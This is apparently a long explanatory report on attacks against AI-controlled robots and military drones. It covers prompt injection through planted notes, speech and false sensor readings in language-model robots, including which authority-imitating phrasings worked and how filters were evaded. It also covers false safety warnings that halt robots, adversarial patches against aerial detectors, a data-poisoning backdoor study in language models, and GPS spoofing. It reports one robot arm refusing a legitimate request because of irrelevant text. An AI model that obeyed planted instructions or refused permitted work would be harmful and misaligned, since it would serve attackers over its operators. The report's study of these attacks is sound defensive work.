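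Notes that looked like generic labels never worked. Notes written to carry the authority of an operator, a safety rule or the system itself worked best, succeeding in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the order. One such note succeeded in an average of 80% of trials across all three models.

Giving the robot a clearer order did not reliably help. Notes that tried to rewrite the sorting rule always failed when the order only named a fruit or a basket, but succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o when the order spelled out the whole rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to replace.

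In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note when it explained its decision. The success rate can therefore be split into two parts:

attack success rate ≈ P(mentions note) × P(complies, given that it mentions note)

| Model | Mentions the note | Complies when it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
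| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o mentioned notes less often than Gemini but was more likely to follow the ones it mentioned. It resisted the attack mostly because it overlooked the notes, which is weak protection because an attacker can try to make them more noticeable. Someone could also catch the attack by reading the explanations before the machine acts.

Samarakoon and colleagues then told the models to ignore any text in the scene. This cut the attack's success rate to 0.3% on Gemini but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Covering all visible text before the image reached the model cut it to zero on every model. This didn't hurt performance on the sorting task, which required no reading, but it would be a serious drawback for a robot that has to read labels in a warehouse or a pharmacy.

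*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two trials in which a real robot arm running on GPT-4o misjudged text in its surroundings. In one, the arm received an order to put a toy rabbit in a box and ignored a genuine handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In the other, it refused a legitimate request because of irrelevant words in a nearby artwork. Making the arm ignore all text would have prevented the second mistake, but the arm would then miss every written warning, including the one about the paint.

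### Text, sound and false sensor readings

A robot can also receive planted words through a microphone or a text-reading program. Dorzhiev tested both routes on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot was supposed to drive to one zone, and the planted messages were meant to send it to another. One message openly cancelled the original order, and two imitated the formatting that sets a developer's instructions apart from other text. Dorzhiev tested each text message 100 times on five language models.

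A model's size did not predict its resistance. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) followed all three messages every time, and so did a Gemma model with about 4 billion. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters always rejected the open countermand but always followed the two imitations. Training may have led them to reject certain phrases without teaching them which text had authority.

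DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed one imitation in 61 of 100 runs, although an earlier test with five runs had suggested a rate of 100%. A model with a true rate of 61% would obey all five times in about one test in twelve, which is a reason for caution about RoboPAIR's perfect score. Fifteen of the 100 runs timed out and were counted as failed attacks, so the rate among completed runs was about 72%.

For the sound test, Dorzhiev put computer-generated speech through a transcription program and gave the result to the DeepSeek model. The program transcribed one message with a word error rate of 92%, but the model still followed it in 29 of 30 runs. Transcription errors are therefore not a dependable defence.

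Dorzhiev also built a filter that checked messages for suspicious wording. It stopped every attack that used a known pattern and 14 of 19 disguised messages. Of the five that got past it, three failed to redirect the robot, but the other two succeeded in 58 of 60 trials between them.

A third route used false sensor readings instead of a planted sentence. The robot's software converted readings from a laser range sensor into a written description of nearby obstacles and put that description into the system prompt. Dorzhiev supplied false readings that showed obstacles in seven of eight directions, with the way ahead clear. The robot stopped in all 30 runs.

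The range-sensor attack required access to the robot's internal network, and an intruder with that access could have sent commands straight to the wheels. But false readings are harder to notice than direct commands, because the robot's logs would record a sensible response to an obstacle, and a monitor that checked whether the model had approved each command would find nothing wrong.

### Warnings that keep a robot stopped

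An attacker who wants to stop a robot from working can exploit its model's caution. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, put short, plausible safety warnings into the audio transcript of a simulated household robot. The warnings contained no harmful request, so the model had no reason to refuse them, and a robot is supposed to stop when warned of danger.

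Steinberg and Gal tested four models with seven versions of the robot's standing instructions. One version told the robot to trust the audio, and the others restricted its use. In tests with the more effective phrases, a single warning stopped the robot in 38% to 74% of trials, depending on the model, and three different warnings stopped it in 79% to 98.3%. Across all models and instructions, success rates for individual phrases were much lower, from 1.7% to 33.9%.

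Repeating the same warning did not reliably make the attack more effective and sometimes made it less so. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. That inference would be sound if the warnings came from separate sensors, but the models could not detect that they all came from one attacker. Warnings about things a camera could check, such as a spill on the floor, mostly had little effect. A claimed fault inside a motor worked better than other descriptions of hazards because no camera image could disprove it.

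Telling the robot to distrust audio created two new problems. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the instruction reduced full stops from 84% to 10%, but the model kept pausing to acknowledge the warnings, and the attack still disrupted 98% of trials. That was only 31.5 points above the rate with no attack, because the instruction made the model stall even when there was no attack. More seriously, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards after being given the instruction.

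Qwen3-VL-32B was by far the most resistant model in the fruit-sorting study. The two experiments differ too much to compare their rates directly, but a model that rejects false orders can evidently still act on false warnings. Removing the model's safety training barely changed how often it stopped, which suggests that the weakness comes from its general tendency to follow instructions.

The study was done entirely in simulation and tested only changes to the robot's instructions. A separate system that verified the speaker, or compared the warning with the motor's actual temperature, might work better.

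### How far this carries to weapons

The target-lock drones now at the front have no written orders that a banner could replace. Planted words can work only if the weapon's software includes a model that reads text, outside text reaches that model, and the model's output affects what the weapon does without a separate check rejecting it.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests would help little in such a weapon. Its planner has to accept orders to do harm, so a planted order to strike a different building could look legitimate. The important difference between a planted order and a real one is who gave it, which the words alone don't reveal.

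If a drone breaks off its attack when it reads or hears that civilians are present, an enemy could protect a real target with a false warning. But a drone that ignored all such warnings might kill the civilians a true one was meant to protect. Checking the warning against other sensors would help where they can see the area, but they may not be able to see inside a building.

An army gets some protection from keeping its system prompt and model secret. The attackers in Burbano and colleagues' study knew the system prompt and could rehearse against the model, and an enemy may be able to do neither. But an enemy could recover the prompt from a captured machine, and could practise on the underlying model if it is publicly available. The plain notes in the fruit-sorting study sometimes worked without any rehearsal.

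The effect of distance and speed is harder to judge. None of these experiments tested a military aircraft. The real car saw its signs in a corridor, and the simulated drone was looking for somewhere to land. A surveillance drone that circles for an hour may have time to read a banner, but a munition in its final dive may not.

They also used older or smaller models than the best available in late 2026. Newer models may be better at recognising whose instructions to follow, but the results so far give no reason to assume that making models larger or better at reading will achieve this.

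### Language models and military drones in 2026

Public evidence of language models commanding military drones comes mainly from development programmes. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group opened a contest with up to $100 million in awards. DIU (2026) asked for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch input into actions by machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, wanted people to give commands in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

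The software is meant to command groups of different drones from different makers, on land, at sea or in the air (Defense One, 2026). According to The Decoder, the contest was to last six months and have five phases, from software development to real-world testing.

Several well-known AI companies have reportedly taken part. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Elon Musk's companies joined. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. Miller (2026) writes in *OpenAI Ventures into Military Tech with Drone Control Challenge* that OpenAI is working with two defence firms the Pentagon selected, and that its role is to convert spoken battlefield commands.

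That role could carry less risk than it first appears, because a model that only translates a commander's speech, received over a protected link, may never see text that an enemy has planted. The orchestrator has a wider job, and an enemy can influence some of the information it uses. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it must turn a command into a detailed plan for several drones and then adapt the plan as new information arrives. NextGen Defense adds that it must combine data from across the fleet.

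Breaking Defense reports that the company Primordial says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators. Voice control alone doesn't prove that a language model plans the mission, because simpler software can match a spoken phrase to a fixed command. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* notes that true military swarming remains largely unproven in combat.

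On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced it had advanced the orchestrator programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the software lets one operator direct a mixed fleet and is part of a plan to field cheap, expendable drones in large numbers. It is still publicly unclear which language models the competing systems use, whether any of them can direct a strike, and whether a red team tested them with planted text and, if so, how they performed. There appears to be no documented case of anyone hijacking a fielded military drone with planted words.

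Donovan said that the human in charge must always understand what the system is doing and why. The model's explanations could help, since in the fruit-sorting study they referred to the hostile note in nearly every successful attack. But an operator directing many drones may not have time to read them, and false sensor readings can produce an explanation that looks sound.

If drones send pictures or written descriptions to an orchestrator, a model that plans for the whole fleet, someone could try to redirect every drone by showing one of them a banner with instructions on it. The banner's text has little chance of working as an order if the drones send only object types and coordinates.

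## Can a weapon's recognition model be fooled, corrupted or stolen?

Planted text does not work against most AI-equipped drones at the front, so an attacker trying to fool their software must target the recognition model itself. Researchers have used printed patterns to make a detector less confident in identifying real cars filmed from 40 to 60 metres up, and to make small tracking drones crash. In 2026 Ukrainian investigators were able to read a Russian drone's targeting code because its computer was not encrypted.

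### How a pattern lowers a detector's score

A detector is a recognition model that finds objects in a picture and gives each one a confidence score, such as 0.9 for a likely truck. The software around it ignores anything that scores below a threshold, so to hide the truck, an attacker only has to push its score below that threshold.

The simplest adversarial examples change every pixel slightly. Suppose that a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight w and adds up the results to get a raw score. An attacker who shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, each in the harmful direction, lowers the score by

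ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If an image has 10,000 pixels, the average weight is 0.02 and each pixel shifts by 0.01, the raw score falls by 2, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range. Real networks are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in a similar way. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which way to shift each pixel to lower the score.

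Changing every pixel requires access to the drone's data feed. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an intruder with such access could probably do something more destructive. A patch, which makes large changes in a small area, doesn't require access to the feed, because anyone can print it and stick it on a roof.

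Since the attacker can't predict the distance, angle or light, the aim is to find the pattern that works best on average. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, write the objective in a form that simplifies to

δ* = arg min over δ of E[ L_attack(x′) + Σ wⱼ Lⱼ(δ) ]

- δ is the pattern, and δ* is the best one the search finds.
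- x′ is a picture of the vehicle with the pattern added, warped to fit the camera's position and recoloured to imitate printing.
- L_attack measures how strongly the model still recognises the vehicle.
- Each Lⱼ is a penalty for something impractical, such as a colour the printer can't produce, and wⱼ sets how much that penalty counts.
- E is the average over many pictures, camera positions and simulated print runs.

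A low average detection score doesn't guarantee that the vehicle is hidden. Suppose a truck normally scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.4. One pattern cuts the score to 0.1 at one height and does nothing at three others, for an average of 0.7. Another cuts it to 0.5 at all four heights. The second pattern has the lower average but never hides the truck. Shrestha and colleagues reduce this problem by not rewarding a pattern for lowering the score further once it is below a set level.

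Requiring one pattern to work from every view also makes it much weaker. Shrestha and colleagues used 24 simulated overhead views to attack a segmentation model, which labels every pixel in a picture. A pattern designed for a single view, with no printing limits, made the model lose an average of 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. A printable pattern that had to work from every view made it lose 3%. Pictures of vanishing vehicles may therefore come from patterns that would fail if the camera moved.

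### From road signs to cars seen from above

In the best-known early physical test, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier read it as a different sign, chosen by the researchers, in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. A classifier only has to name the sign it is given, while a detector first has to find the sign in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply, reported that such signs did not fool the standard detectors of the time.

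Hartnett and colleagues, from the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University, tested patches in aerial video. Their drone followed a Jeep around a desert property in California and filmed 22 videos, mostly from about 120 metres. In digital tests, a large patch had reduced one detector's accuracy score from 0.45 to zero, but the printed patches, some more than a metre wide, didn't work as intended in any frame.

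Close-up phone pictures of the same printouts did confuse the detectors, so the printing was probably not the main problem. The researchers suspected that the difference in scale was. One patch had been designed on satellite images where it would have spanned 48 metres of ground, about 40 times the width of the printout. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Training some patches to cope with changes of size did not help.

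Newer tests are less discouraging for an attacker. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results for real cars filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. At the lower height, a roof patch of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres cut the detector's score to between 20% and 34% of normal. From the drone, the scores fell to 21%, 51% and 75% of normal. The table of physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the filming may be older than the paper.

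These percentages measure how far the detector's score fell, not the share of cars it missed. A car that normally scores 0.9 would still score about 0.67 after the weakest attack, which is high enough for many systems to count as a detection. The attacker also had full knowledge of the detector, an older design called YOLOv3, and the test used only three cars.

Strips laid on the ground around a car worked best in digital tests but did worse than roof patches outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement or changes in viewpoint make the strips less effective, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

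Some of a roof patch's effect may come from covering the roof, whatever the pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a designed patch cut detection accuracy from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern of the same size also cut it to 20%. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the mere presence of an object on the vehicle accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success against detectors. Without such a comparison, an attack's success rate is weak evidence that the pattern itself works.

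Distance and camera angle mattered much more than lighting in the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues. Seen from almost directly overhead, a two-metre decal fooled the segmentation model in 69.1% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, 18.2% at 30 to 40 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. It never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

A camera can't capture detail smaller than its pixels. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide. A zoom lens would restore the detail, which would help the drone recognise its target but also capture more of the hostile pattern.

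Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 pairs of photographs in the scaled height range showed a successful attack. If the true success rate were 13.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of 21 straight failures, so the test can't rule out the 12.1% rate found in simulation. The researchers warn against applying the 13.3% upper bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

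A failed attack can also make a model look safer than it is. Attacks on one segmentation model in the study initially succeeded only 0.5% of the time. The researchers then found that their search for a pattern had broken down. After they fixed it, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

Drones are also used to find people. *VFACamou* (2026) describes printed clothing designed to hide a moving wearer from drone reconnaissance and reports that the clothing outperformed earlier designs in physical tests.

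### Pulling a tracking drone off its distance

A tracker follows one object that someone has already selected. In *FlyTrap* (2025), Xie, Fakih and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, attacked trackers with a printed umbrella. Many tracking drones draw a box around a person and move to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as moving away and flies the drone forward.

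The umbrella's pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. An object's width in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the box is half its proper width, the drone halves its distance to bring the box back to that width. A drone 12 metres away would move in to 6 metres. Some patterns contain smaller versions of themselves, so the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches.

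The team flew three commercial drones ten times each without knowing their tracking models.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 80% |

Nine metres is close enough to catch a drone with a net gun. The team also reports success rates of 100% against trackers whose workings it knew fully, but in those tests a person carried the drone towards the umbrella.

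The target-lock drones described earlier also have to track a selected object, so they may have related weaknesses. But they are meant to hit their target, so pulling one closer wouldn't help a soldier under attack. It would be more useful to move the lock onto something harmless, which the umbrella tests didn't attempt. Those tests also took place at short range, against drones flying far more slowly than a munition in its final dive.

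### Corrupting a model before delivery

Suppose an attacker poisons a training set with pictures of tanks that carry a particular painted mark, all labelled as civilian trucks. The model learns to recognise unmarked tanks, but also learns that the mark means "truck". If the test pictures contain no marked tanks, nobody notices the flaw before the enemy paints the mark on its own vehicles.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 hostile documents reliably planted a backdoor in language models trained from scratch, at every size tested from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred documents were not enough. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

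The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or roughly 400,000 of 260 billion word pieces. Adding more clean data did not weaken the attack.

The simple backdoor made the model produce nonsense. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the finding applies only to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The Decoder notes that earlier studies found more complex attacks much harder, and that an attacker still has to get the material into the training set.

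For military recognition models, the study is mainly a warning against relying on a large training set for protection. It tested text, not images, so its figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to a drone's detector. A backdoor that only produces nonsense could still matter in a weapon, because a detector that stopped working whenever it saw a certain mark would protect whatever carried that mark.

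Military training sets are probably smaller and better guarded than collections of text from the open internet, which makes poisoned data easier to find. If 250 of 10,000 pictures are poisoned, a random check of 100 has a 92% chance of including at least one. With 250 in a million, the chance is 2.5%. The inspector must also recognise a poisoned picture, which would be easy if it had the wrong label but harder if it had been subtly altered.

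Guarding the training set well may not be enough, because developers rarely train a model from scratch. The detectors in both Hartnett and colleagues' and Woo and Lee's tests were first trained on a public collection of everyday photographs, then adapted using aerial pictures. An army that builds on a public model in this way also depends on data it never controlled. Further training may weaken a backdoor planted at the first stage, but it isn't guaranteed to.

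If developers retrain a model on footage from the front, an enemy could also use decoys to corrupt the training data, without breaking into a computer.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them, a cheap fixed-wing Molniya, killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

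Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, gives the evidence that no pilot was flying the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the wreckage, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars.

An operator apparently sent the drone to the petrol station, where the software was supposed to choose the exact object to hit, probably a propane tank. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone failed to get around an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering.

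The minicomputer's storage was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said experts could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, along with code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

The code is the strongest evidence that the drone was autonomous. A missing antenna alone is weak evidence, because a drone can follow stored coordinates with decades-old technology, but DroneXL points out that such a drone wouldn't need a Jetson. All the evidence still comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that the newspaper's reporters photographed came from two other drones. A person also chose the petrol station, so the weapon could have selected its own target only if that target was the tank.

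According to The Insider, CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

### What an opponent can do with a readable model

The accounts mention terrain images and code but not the model's parameters. The minicomputer must have stored those too, because the drone had no radio link to a model running elsewhere. Anyone who can copy the minicomputer's storage therefore probably gets the model as well.

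Defenders can use some of the information without knowing machine learning. A city can use a list of target types to decide what to cover, move or imitate with decoys. Local air defence officials in Zaporizhzhia said the autonomous tests had concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. The terrain images show where the drone can navigate by camera, and perhaps its route, which helps defenders decide where to place guns and nets.

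An opponent's engineers can also test a working copy of the model on thousands of pictures of their own vehicles and learn which angles, paint schemes and covers it misses. They can then hide a vehicle from the model without putting a strange pattern on its roof.

An attacker with a copy of the model can also design much more effective adversarial patterns. In video tests of the umbrella, Xie and colleagues measured an average success rate of 53.6% against the model the pattern was designed for and 4.0% against other models. A simpler pattern that looked like a standing person averaged 13.1% on other models, and a pattern of this type fooled all three commercial drones. Keeping a model secret therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

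The opponent could put the model into its own drones, although a model trained to find Ukrainian petrol stations would need further training before it was much use to Ukraine.

Copying the model from one drone's storage does not let an opponent command the others, and these drones had no radio to receive commands. To plant a backdoor, the opponent would still have to get into the Russian developers' data or software.

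Knowledge of a model's weaknesses can also go out of date. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so they could fix them. Retraining might remove a weakness found in July's wreckage, but the weakness might also remain, since developers often build a new version from the last one.

Ukrainian investigators have linked the same type of minicomputer to at least three other Russian weapons: the V2U drone, a version of the Shahed and the S-71M cruise missile. These weapons may not run the same software, but investigators who have learned to extract data from one board will find it easier to extract data from the next, unless its storage is encrypted.

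### Has anyone done this in battle?

DARPA's statement that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings is consistent with the published record. The closest example is probably the umbrella, which brought down commercial drones outdoors, but those drones were unarmed and their pilots were cooperating with the test.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. When a munition misses, its owner may never learn whether a pattern fooled it, the light was bad or the software failed. The Lancet that swerved into debris in 2024 would have looked much the same whichever of these was the cause. An army with a pattern that worked would also have good reason to keep it secret.

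Armies may have little need for adversarial patches. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch is a serious threat only if nothing simpler does the same job, and a tarpaulin or a wooden decoy often will. A patch makes most sense when the vehicle has to stay in use and in plain view, or when the software has to fail without people noticing anything unusual.

DARPA set up SABER to replace these guesses with measurements. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme to attack existing autonomous ground vehicles and drones in battlefield conditions. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, after four months of planning, a red team spends nine months on ground vehicles and nine on drones, then writes up the methods in a short final phase.

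The programme counts only attacks that make the AI perform badly, such as breaking into a data link to corrupt the model's input. It excludes break-ins that only shut the vehicle down. The red team tries to reduce ground vehicles' average speed across difficult terrain and to make drones' reconnaissance and strike missions fail.

Bastian's briefing gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

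R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale, and the θ values are weights that add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. Each exercise has four experiments, and the goal is for R to be 40% higher in the last than in the first.

R rises when attacks are cheaper or quicker, as well as when they do more damage. Suppose the weights are equal, a vehicle keeps 80% of its speed, and time and cost are both 0.5. R is then about 1.67. If the team cut time and cost to 0.24 without slowing the vehicle further, R would rise to 2.34 and meet the 40% target. This is a reasonable way to measure a red team's skill, since an enemy also cares about time and money. But a high R wouldn't by itself show that a weapon is easy to stop, so the separate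 figures for P will matter more.

Because SABER combines attacks on several parts of a system, it may also show whether a weak adversarial patch can fool a drone whose other sensors the enemy has already disrupted. The exercises focus on recognition models, so they will provide little evidence about drones that use language models to plan.

New projects were still starting in 2026. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. On 4 May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

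DARPA appears to have published no results by early December 2026. If the 24 months began with Kitware's contract, the drone exercise would start around mid-2027 and finish in early 2028. Bastian's plan also divides the work into open and classified parts, so the public may never see some findings.

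## Which military drones have been hijacked or misdirected in practice?

Armed groups and armies have watched video from enemy drones, captured the drones and sent them off course. Nearly all publicly known cases involve radio signals or ordinary computer networks. As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case in which an attacker got in through the AI model.

The evidence tends to be weaker for more specific claims. Wreckage can show that a drone came down in the wrong country, but further evidence is needed to show that an enemy caused it, and still more to show that the enemy chose where it came down.

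| Case | Well established | Unproved or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| US drone video in Iraq, reported in 2009 | Militants recorded the video | Little |
| RQ-170 in Iran, 2011 | Iran had the aircraft, nearly intact | That spoofing brought it down |
| University of Texas tests, 2012 and 2013 | Spoofing moved a helicopter drone and a yacht | That it works as well on military receivers |
| Russian drones over Ukraine, 2024 | Many failed to reach a target | How many Ukraine misdirected |
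| Servers for Russian drone software, 2025 | The developers reported a break-in | Any effect on drones in flight |
| Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states, 2026 | Drones strayed during Russian interference | That Russia chose where they went |
| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | Two accidents | No sign of an attack |

### From Iraq to Ukraine

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from US Predator drones, using a $26 program made for picking up satellite downloads. They could do this because the video was unencrypted. American troops had found the recordings on captured laptops. US officials said the militants had not taken control of a drone. The evidence of the interception is strong because it came from the Americans, whose video was intercepted.

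Two years later Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link and then sent false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction. The drone's condition is consistent with a controlled landing, but a drone that has lost its link might also come down fairly gently on its own. Military aircraft normally use encrypted GPS signals, which are much harder to counterfeit than civilian ones. Iran could have jammed the encrypted signals and counterfeited the civilian ones, if the drone switched to those. Iran does not seem to have published navigation records that would show what happened.

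A University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys showed that GPS spoofing can work. In June 2012 the team spoofed a small helicopter drone in New Mexico. The false signal made the drone appear to be climbing, so its autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to stop it from hitting the ground. In 2013 the team led a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean without setting off an alarm on the bridge. These results make Iran's account more plausible but don't confirm it, because both targets used civilian GPS and their owners had agreed to the tests.

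In Ukraine, both sides pick up video from enemy drones that transmit it unencrypted, much as the militants did in Iraq. Ukraine also spoofs the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at its cities. Russia launched 188 drones one night in November 2024, and the Ukrainian air force said it shot down 76, lost track of about 95, probably because of electronic warfare, and saw five head for Belarus. These figures are good evidence of large-scale interference, although the drones it lost track of may include some that crashed by themselves and decoys that were never going to hit anything.

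The evidence of malware is weaker. In spring 2025 Russian social media accounts warned that captured Ukrainian drones carried code that could damage a computer's USB port or stop anyone from reprogramming the drone. In July 2025 the Russian developers of "1001", modified software for Chinese-made DJI drones, said that hackers had broken into the servers that distribute the software and its updates. The developers had little reason to invent this, so the break-in probably happened. But they said the software itself was free of malware, and nobody has shown that the hackers took over a drone.

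### How a false signal leads a drone away

A satellite receiver works out its position from the time each signal takes to arrive. For each satellite i it measures an apparent distance:

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c × b

Here x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's known position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's own clock. Position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Extra satellites let the receiver check the signals, because a single wrong one will be inconsistent with the rest.

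Spoofed signals can pass this check if they imitate several satellites and all fit the same false position. The check tests whether the signals are consistent with one another and doesn't verify that they came from space.

Many drones also have inertial sensors, which estimate movement without an outside signal. Their errors build up over time, so the software has to allow some disagreement with the satellite position and usually corrects the inertial estimate to match it. A sudden jump of 10 km may raise an alarm, but a false position that drifts slowly may stay within the tolerance, and the inertial estimate then drifts with it. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* relays a similar account from Latvian experts, who say Russia can gradually alter a drone's path while the drone still appears to be on its programmed course.

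The autopilot does the rest. It steers so that the reported position stays on the planned route. If the false signal adds an offset d to the drone's true position, then

true position = planned position − d

If the drone's reported position is offset 20 km to the east, the drone flies 20 km west of its route while its log shows it on course. An offset that grew by 5 metres for every 100 metres flown would reach 20 km after 400 km.

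Leading one drone to a chosen place is hard because the attacker has to know roughly where it is and adjust the signal as it moves. Broadcasting the same false position to a whole region requires no tracking, but the effect on any one drone is hard to predict. Jamming gives even less control. A drone that loses satellite signals and falls back on inertial sensors with a heading error of one degree will be about 10 km off its route after 600 km. Enemy interference can therefore cause a drone to cross a border without anyone intending it.

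### The Baltic drones of 2026

Ukraine spent much of 2026 attacking Russia's Baltic ports, which handle nearly 40% of Russian oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The drones fly close to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and some have strayed into those countries. In March 2026 drones came down in all three, and one hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant. In August 2025 a drone had left a crater in Estonia's Tartu County. The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025) quotes the head of the Estonian security service, who thought it was a Ukrainian drone diverted by Russian jamming.

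The most damaging incident came on 7 May, when drones entered Latvia from Russia and an explosion damaged four empty tanks at an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. Nobody was hurt. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that schools closed, three municipalities had air-raid alerts and French jets scrambled for NATO. Latvia's defence minister resigned within days, and the government then collapsed.

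Accounts of the strike differ on how many drones hit the depot. Höller reports that two did. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* reports that one exploded there, a second crashed in a field and a third flew back out of Latvia. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* reported debris at the depot while searchers were still looking for a possible second crash site.

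On 19 May a drone flew from Russia into the south-eastern corner of Estonia at about noon. Two Romanian F-16s on a training flight from Lithuania identified it by sight and shot it down with a single missile at 12:14. This was the first time a jet on NATO's Baltic mission had fired a missile in defence of the alliance. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes the drone as "likely of Ukrainian origin" and reports heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time.

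On 26 May Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, told Reuters that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in its Kaliningrad exclave, up from three in early 2025, and that they could falsify GPS signals up to 450 km away. He did not explain how anyone had measured the range, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026). There is also civilian evidence of the interference. In the port of Klaipėda, online bus timetables stop working during the worst spells, which come when Ukrainian drones are attacking Russia.

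The range probably does not apply to most drones. Satellite-navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks a distant transmitter on the ground. A common approximation for the greatest distance, in kilometres, is

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the transmitter and receiver in metres. A reach of 450 km from ground level requires a receiver about 12 km up, where airliners fly. At 1,000 metres a drone would be out of reach beyond about 130 km, or 170 km if the antenna stood 100 metres above its surroundings. Rēzekne is more than 300 km from the nearest part of Kaliningrad. If Russian signals diverted the drones of 7 May, they probably came from somewhere closer, and the 36 antennas are evidence of what Russia can do, not of what happened that night.

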